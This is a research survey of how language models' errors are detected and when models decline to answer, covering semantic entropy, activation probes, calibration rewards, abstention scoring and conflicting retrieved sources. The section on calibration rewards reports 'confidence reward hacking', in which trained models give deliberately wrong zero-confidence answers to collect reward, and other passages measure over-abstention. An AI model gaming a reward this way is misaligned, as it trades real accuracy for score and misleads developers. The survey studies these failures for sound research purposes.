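When a model gives different answers to the same question, the disagreement is a warning that an answer may be wrong. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for the same person. Software can check for this by asking a question several times with random sampling and measuring how often the answers match, though ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. Answers still vary in late-2026 models, even on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get such questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

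Counting matches is simple for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where two sentences can express the same fact in different words. *Semantic entropy*, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. It draws ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a specialised program decides. In the simplest version, set out in *HalluScan* (2026), p_k is the share of answers in group k, and

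H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D instead. If seven of ten answers name G12C and three name G12D, the entropy H is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the same 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now old. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and compared fresh answers with the original claim. This method also did better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

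The grouping step can cause false alarms. In one test, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups and flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service. Results also vary with the test set. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its benchmark, compared with 0.825 for the best run of its own 31-feature detector. To reduce computation, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts it from the model's internal state without repeated sampling.

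### Classifiers trained on activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is right. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but training one requires answers already marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give.

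A probe may also learn patterns specific to its training questions. Farquhar and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset from the test questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) got AUROCs of about 0.9 on errors that varied between samples. Their scores may be higher partly because their probe was a small neural network reading whichever layer of the model worked best in validation, while Farquhar and colleagues fitted a simpler classifier to the final layer.

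### Errors that repeat in every sample

If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when the model reliably answers correctly. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and state that it does not help with consistent errors such as misconceptions learned from training data.

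Tan, Sun and colleagues measured this blind spot. They sampled 15 more answers for each wrong one and called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent and varying errors, using four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations of model and question set.

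| Signal | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

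Semantic entropy fell from the best of the untrained methods to the worst. This follows almost directly from its definition, because samples of a self-consistent error don't disagree, while some right answers vary between samples and so appear more doubtful. An operator using semantic entropy could therefore send these right answers for review and let self-consistent errors through.

Estimates of how often models repeat the same wrong answer across samples depend on the model, the questions and the sampling settings. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading-comprehension dataset. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, Tan, Sun and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number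 of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make. It also misses the error when a coding agent writes the same wrong patch on every attempt.

In long answers, an early mistake can have a similar effect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. Once a false claim is in the text, the model conditions on it, and its uncertainty about the next token soon falls back.

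*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that ordinary probes also "fail fundamentally" on self-consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that their probes did worse on these errors but stayed well above chance. Adding a second model improved the probes, because models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. When a much larger model from the same family checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's own activations.

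### Whether confidence causes a model to abstain

An operator can use any of these signals from outside the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated in four phases whether models themselves rely on confidence when they decline to answer. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

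In phase 1, the models had to choose an answer, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of the option it chose, after dividing the scores by 4.1 to correct strong overconfidence. This measure had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90.

In phase 2, the models could also abstain as a fifth option, and GPT-4o did so on 56.6% of questions. Its phase 1 confidence predicted these choices with a standardised effect of 0.99, roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant documents or the question's wording and topic. At 77% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

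GPT-4o's confidence explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether it abstained (a pseudo-R² of 0.106), and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. If it had abstained on exactly the 57% of questions where it was least confident, its accuracy should have risen to around 90%, because its confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.90.

Phase 3 tested whether confidence causes abstention in Gemma, the only model whose activations the researchers altered. They computed the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the effect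 to changed confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

The causal evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and the probability it gave to abstaining. The difference they added may have included a direct push towards or away from abstaining. Gemma's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.62. Under the intervention, accuracy on answered questions was 59.2% when the model answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%.

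In phase 4, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. The models abstained more at higher thresholds but did not apply them literally. Even when its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the most effective one.

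Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but in all four models it improved predictions of when the model would abstain. Kumaran and colleagues see this as consistent with a separate self-evaluation process. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that current evidence does not establish that models monitor their own states. They re-examined two other kinds of experiment. In one, classifiers that saw only the input predicted the model's internal state as well as the model itself did. In the other, models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of the input.

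### Rewards for stating calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but a badly chosen reward can teach it to give wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards that depend on the stated confidence c, with one formula for right answers and another for wrong ones. The ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores c, so it gives the model no incentive to state c accurately. A reward based on the Brier score alone gives −(1−c)² for right answers and −c² for wrong ones, so a model can always get the maximum reward of 0 by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B with this reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

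A scheme by Damani and colleagues adds one point for a right answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

p · [1 − (1−c)²] − (1−p) · c².

The slope with respect to c is 2(p−c), so the expected reward is highest at c = p, when the model states its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with accuracy and is never worse than the 0 for giving up. If developers double the calibration penalty, the best expected reward becomes p(2p−1). This is negative when p is below one half, so on these harder questions the model does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

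Tan, Lin and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. It appeared in Qwen 2.5 3B on questions about a set of documents from which the researchers had removed two at random:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| One point plus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| One point plus doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
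| One point plus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The logarithmic penalty makes giving up worthwhile below a 65% chance of being right, which is consistent with the larger losses. The doubled Brier penalty did almost no harm on one mathematics dataset, but on a harder one accuracy fell to nearly zero. One reward that passed the theoretical test for avoiding this incentive still lowered accuracy on the harder dataset's easy questions from 53% to 33%. All the models in these experiments were small, with about four billion parameters or fewer.

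Even when training improves a model's predictions of its own accuracy, those predictions may miss errors the model repeats. Yax and colleagues trained their ten models, each with an added probe, to predict their own accuracy. On topics held out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. They then compared the predictions with *output consistency*, defined as 1 − H / ln M, where H is the entropy of the model's choice among M options. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical topics absent from training, the predictions correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

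So on unfamiliar topics, the training had mostly produced a low-compute estimate of how consistently the model would answer. On many of the four-option medical questions, the model chose the same wrong option almost every time. The predicted accuracy was still high for many of these, and it never fell below the 25% expected from guessing on any of the medical questions.

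## Scoring a model that may decline to answer

Even with a good confidence signal, when a model should decline to answer depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Most tests of language models don't take this harm into account.

### How a penalty sets the threshold

*Abstention* means declining to answer a question, or replying that the available information does not settle it. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts L points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

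p − (1 − p) · L

points from answering. This beats the 0 points for abstaining only when p exceeds L / (1 + L). A tester who wants answers only above a threshold t therefore sets the penalty at L = t / (1 − t).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. The reasoning goes back to C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which covers recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it.

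Most benchmarks deduct nothing for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. But under its rubric, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

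The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 20 |

Model B scores higher than model A when the penalty exceeds one third. When the penalty exceeds 1.5, model A scores below zero, which is lower than the score of a program that replies "I don't know" to every question.

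OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show the same reversal on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini also got more than three quarters of them wrong, so with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer it would score −56 points per 100 questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead in accuracy had come from its greater readiness to guess.

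### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Model A has 100% coverage and 40% selective risk. Model B has 60% coverage and a selective risk of 10/60, or 17%.

A model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions. If model A withheld 40 of its answers at random, it would on average give 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones, down from 40 wrong, but its selective risk would still be 40%. If model B is model A with a filter added, the filter withheld 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which is much better than chance.

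A low selective risk can mislead too, because a system can achieve it by answering very few questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about, so these figures do not show which model is better at deciding when to abstain.

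A *risk–coverage curve* makes the comparison fair by showing the selective risk at every level of coverage. Suppose a model's ten answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right and wrong. Selective risk is 0 if the operator releases only the top three answers, 0.17 with the top six and 0.40 with all ten. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Here the AURC is the average risk over the ten coverage levels, which is about 0.20. It would be 0.11 if all six right answers came first, and about 0.40 if the order were random.

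A model that abstains on its own gives only one point on this plot. Testers can still compare it with a filter by setting the filter's threshold so that both answer the same share of questions.

Coverage and selective risk also determine whether answering is worthwhile. With a threshold of 75%, a system scores higher than one that always abstains only if more than 75% of its answers are right. Model B meets this condition with 83%, but model A, with 60%, would score higher by always abstaining.

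*Over-abstention* is declining when an answer would have been better. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) measures it as the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. This works for questions that are either clear or ambiguous. When the model may not know the answer, however, this measure can count sensible abstentions as errors, since declining an answerable question is sensible if the model would have got it wrong. The better measure in that case is the share of answers that would have been right but that the system withholds, which is 10 out of 60 for model B's filter.

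### Forcing a guess after each abstention

To calculate that share, a tester has to know what the model would have answered. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage test. The model first answers or abstains, and after each abstention a second prompt forces a best guess. *Error capture* is the share of all wrong answers and guesses for which the model had first abstained. *Correct-answer retention* is the share of all correct answers and guesses that the model gave in the first stage. Their sum minus one, J, is 1 if the model abstains on every question it would get wrong and no others, and 0 if it abstains at random.

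I-CALM is a prompt containing a request for a confidence figure with each answer, stated payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and five principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a filter that released the answers with the highest stated confidence. The next table shows their results for GPT-5 mini, converted to counts per 100 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that covers many obscure subjects.

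| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right guesses withheld | Wrong guesses withheld | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "I don't know" instruction | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 | 0.35 |
| Filter on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 8 | 35 | 0.48 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 | 0.44 |

The plain instruction produced by far the fewest errors, but it withheld more right answers than it gave. With Llama-3-8B, it cut coverage to 0.2%. A method with a low J can still be the right choice, because J measures how well the method picks out errors, and the number of errors an operator can tolerate depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 3, the plain instruction would score slightly above zero on GPT-5 mini, the filter about −16 and I-CALM about −24.

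Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved J by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative with the same coverage. Almost all of the gain came from Llama, where J rose from 0.28 to 0.49. The gain was modest on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the simple confidence filter did better than I-CALM on GPT-5 mini. Each part of the prompt still helped GPT-5 mini. Removing the request for a confidence figure cut coverage from 56% to 25%. Removing the payoffs raised coverage to 76%, but it also raised selective risk from 36% to 43%.

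### Stating the penalty in the question

A model cannot choose the right threshold unless it is told the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open-rubric* evaluation, in which each question includes the scoring rules for wrong answers and abstentions. Students in an exam similarly guess freely if wrong answers carry no penalty and guess less if they lose marks. The proposal applies to existing benchmarks because the leaderboards developers use to compare models rarely include specialised hallucination tests.

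Their wording rewards abstaining instead of penalizing errors. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t / (1 − t), so the best strategy is the same as before.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. Scores are in points per question.

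| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 on accuracy, but it scored slightly higher than both when each wrong answer lost a point and the models had not been told about the penalty. It answered about 30% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4. When the models were told about the penalty, all four scored higher, and Claude was last again.

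When the question included no scoring rule, the safeguard lowered accuracy in every model, from 0.71 to 0.61 in Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. With the rule included, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, it did this without abstaining, by picking the better of the two answers.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The runs used default settings and did not equalise computing costs, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that hedged answers such as "I would guess" fit poorly into the categories of right, wrong and abstaining.

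### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. They may have been following the rule, or they may have abstained more because the prompt mentions abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these explanations using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three post-training stages in four model families. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. Others added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows average abstention rates on 500 questions.

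| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise.

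The flat row alone does not prove that the model ignored the threshold. Abstention was already at 93%, and a model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain on them at every threshold. Those estimates would have been too low, though. P(True) is the model's own probability that its answer is true. At a 50% threshold, a filter using P(True), corrected against known answers, could have released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those released would have been right.

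Individual decisions give clearer evidence. A model whose belief about an answer stays the same should never decline at one threshold and then answer at a higher one. Without the added line, the models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's beliefs, and that random variation could add some reversals.

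Moon also gave the models the missing probability. Each prompt included the model's own answer and the chance that it was right, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They scored 0.18 when the prompt posed the decision in the abstract, with no question attached.

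In small open models, then, a high abstention rate mostly reflects how the prompt presents the option to abstain. The evidence for larger models is less clear. Across eight other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the higher threshold changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points when the prompt included the added line. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to a stated probability, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31, but barely changed their decisions about their own answers. When the prompt contained only the scoring rule, OLMo 2 32B scored better than always abstaining at a 75% threshold, which none of the 12 smaller versions did with the same prompt.

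Moon tested no frontier models. GPT-4o and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested do abstain more as the threshold rises, but the overall abstention rate cannot show whether they decline the right questions. Results from Zong and colleagues suggest that commercial models can also fail to adjust properly to the stakes. When they raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when its confidence exceeded 99%, but its selective risk stayed at about 42%. When they offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, it should never have answered, but it still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

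### Questions without a usable answer

Every question in the tests so far has a known answer, but real requests often don't have one. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram. The owner doesn't state the dog's weight, so a model that names a dose has made one up.

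AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not. It covers six reasons to abstain:

- **Unknown answer.** Nobody has established the answer, and more detail would not help.
- **False premise.** The question assumes something untrue, such as a second Nobel Prize for a scientist who won one.
- **Stale knowledge.** The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
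- **Subjective question.** The answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Missing context.** A problem leaves out a fact needed to solve it.
- **Unclear intent.** The wording fits several questions, as when somebody asks for the release date of a film title that several films share.

The list leaves out disagreement between retrieved documents. Kirichenko and colleagues made some mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

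Abstention recall varied from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical dataset. Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters abstained hardly any better than the 8-billion-parameter version. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions abstained better on some datasets and worse on others.

The most surprising result from Kirichenko and colleagues was that training models to write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer made them abstain less. They compared two of these *reasoning models*, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants developers had built them from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, the subjects on which this training concentrates. Giving s1.1 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy, but its abstention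 stayed level or got worse. More reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

The models' reasoning often included the fact that information was missing, but their final answers did not reflect it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable solutions causes this, because it rewards definite answers. Results from the training stages of Tülu 3 are consistent with this explanation. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, although not on those with missing context, and the final stage, which used verifiable rewards, made abstention worse. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision.

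Later studies mostly agree. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but still fail to indicate this in their answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from several families with their ordinary versions and again found a wider gap between answering and abstaining after reasoning training. The models used many tokens on questions they should have declined, and rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

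*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) extends the result to robot instructions, using 6,069 image-instruction pairs. Six models abstained on an average of 41.3% of instructions that named an object missing from the image, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT 5.4 family, model size had little effect on abstention, and higher reasoning settings lowered it.

Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with another wrong one. With the right option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions, the Claude models on 36–49% and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the right option should have pushed abstention close to 100%, but it added only 1.5 to 11.1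 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The high rates are not necessarily over-abstention, since a model may be unable to identify the right answer even when it is listed. But the small increases mean that, for most models, abstention barely depended on whether the right answer was available.

### Training a model to notice missing information

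If a model already detects a missing fact, training may only need to make it act on that. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested this by training three Qwen3 reasoning models on one problem. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, but it gives the rate after the sixteenth minute and omits the rate for the earlier minutes. A frozen copy of each model received the problem with an extra instruction to abstain if it was unanswerable. The trained copy received only the problem, and ten updates moved its token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. This training required no answer key.

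On a test of 744 questions, some of them from AbstentionBench, Qwen3-4B's success rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1% after training. With the instruction alone, the rate was 74.8%. On answerable questions, the trained model's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it wrongly abstained on 3.2% of them, up from zero. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar, but for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the instruction worked better than the training.

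When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, abstention did not improve, so the benefit depended on the gap in the problem. It also depended on the choice of problem. Training on either of two complicated puzzles brought almost no benefit, and on both of them the instructed copy hardly differed from the ordinary one. Every unanswerable question in their test lacked necessary information, so the study does not show whether the method also helps when a question is complete but the model doesn't know the answer.

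Itai and colleagues found some connection between the two cases inside Qwen3-4B. They computed the average difference in activations between matched pairs of questions, such as one about a real novel and one about an invented novel, and added it to the model's activations as it answered. The differences for ambiguous questions, unknown subjects and harmful requests each affected abstention on the other two types as well. Adding them also raised over-abstention, so they work more like a general control for caution than a detector of bad questions.

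A bare refusal may also leave the dog owner unsure what information to provide. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang) rewards a model during reinforcement learning for identifying the missing information as well as for abstaining.

### Training the decision or filtering the answers

For gaps in knowledge, developers can train the model to abstain or leave the model alone and filter its answers by confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches by splitting selective risk at coverage c into three terms:

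risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G_ans is the net number of answers that training has corrected, as a share of the answers given. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. For the filter that turns model A into model B, the formula gives 0.4 / 0.6 − 0 − (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.75, or 17%.

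They applied the formula to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The original model would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. The figure was 84.6% for a filter on the original model that used semantic entropy, the disagreement in meaning between repeated answers. TruthRL's lower risk came from its better answers, which contributed about 5 points.

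Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and then filtered the answers with a probe on the model's activations. At the same coverage, average selective risk was 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL, and filtering did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, and on the other two models average risk was 0.3 points higher than with TruthRL. The filter's more dependable benefit is that an operator can change coverage by moving a threshold. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

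In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also got their clearest gains from a filter. They trained a separate set of weights in Qwen3-14B to judge whether a proposed answer was right, then released answers above thresholds of 65% and 85%. Compared with using the model's own corrected P(True), the filter raised average coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Four variants of reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement.

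Terven and colleagues identify a mathematical obstacle to such training. Their method compares the rewards of several replies to the same question. If none of the replies is an abstention, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. The differences between the rewards stay the same, so that question provides no training signal about the threshold.

Moon's attempt to train OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds also failed. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when also asked to reply in a few words. A version trained at four thresholds behaved more regularly, but the same request still stopped it from abstaining.

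Penalties also increase the effect of grading mistakes on a model's score. Terven and colleagues graded answers by exact matching with a list of accepted wordings. A person reviewed 150 replies with the help of ChatGPT and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. Marking a right answer wrong lowers a model's score by 1 point without a penalty, but by 4 points with a penalty of 3, because the answer scores −3 instead of 1. Correcting these mistakes barely changed the filter's advantage on TriviaQA.

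One weakness of filters is that their thresholds depend on the questions used to set them. Terven and colleagues calibrated their filter on TriviaQA and then applied it to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. It did better than the model's own P(True) but still scored lower than always abstaining. Moon found the same problem when moving a P(True) filter from TriviaQA to the more obscure questions of PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the filter released 29% of the answers, and too few of them were right to justify giving any.

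## When sources disagree

Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds passages related to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt, with an instruction to answer from them. This fills gaps in the model's knowledge but adds another way to fail silently. Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays. The search finds the museum's website, which lists Monday hours, and a travel blog, which lists the museum as closed on Mondays. Standard RAG software passes both to the model without comparing them. The model can then write "The museum is open on Mondays from ten to five" as fluently as if the sources had agreed, and cite the website. A reader who follows the link finds the claim confirmed and doesn't learn that the blog contradicts it.

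Such *source conflicts* are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of questions, even though the questions were unambiguous. It also cites WikiContradict, a 2024 benchmark of passages that Wikipedia editors had tagged as contradictory. Leading models of the time often ignored these contradictions and answered overconfidently.

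### Causes of conflict and how to respond

A retrieved document can contradict another document or something the model learned in training. Readers can open both documents when two disagree, but when a document contradicts the model's training, they see only the document's version unless the model's answer includes the other one. Neither source should automatically take precedence, because the document may correct outdated knowledge or may be wrong about something the model learned correctly.

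Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that the right response depends on the cause of the conflict. The table follows their categories and adds the option of asking the user.

| Cause | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated information | Web pages put the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage at 35, 37 or 38 | Prefer the most recent figure |
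| Error or misinformation | Pages give 4 April and 30 May 2017 as the start of the same television season | Prefer the reliable source and leave out the false date |
| Differing opinions or research findings | Sources disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Report both sides neutrally |
| Ambiguous question | "Who has the biggest airport?" could refer to land area or passenger numbers | Answer for each meaning, or ask which one the user wants |

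A response that suits one cause of disagreement can be wrong for another. When asked about the television season, one model wrote that it "premiered" on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May. This would be a sensible way to combine the dates if both were correct, but here it repeated an error, even though every sentence cited a page that supported it.

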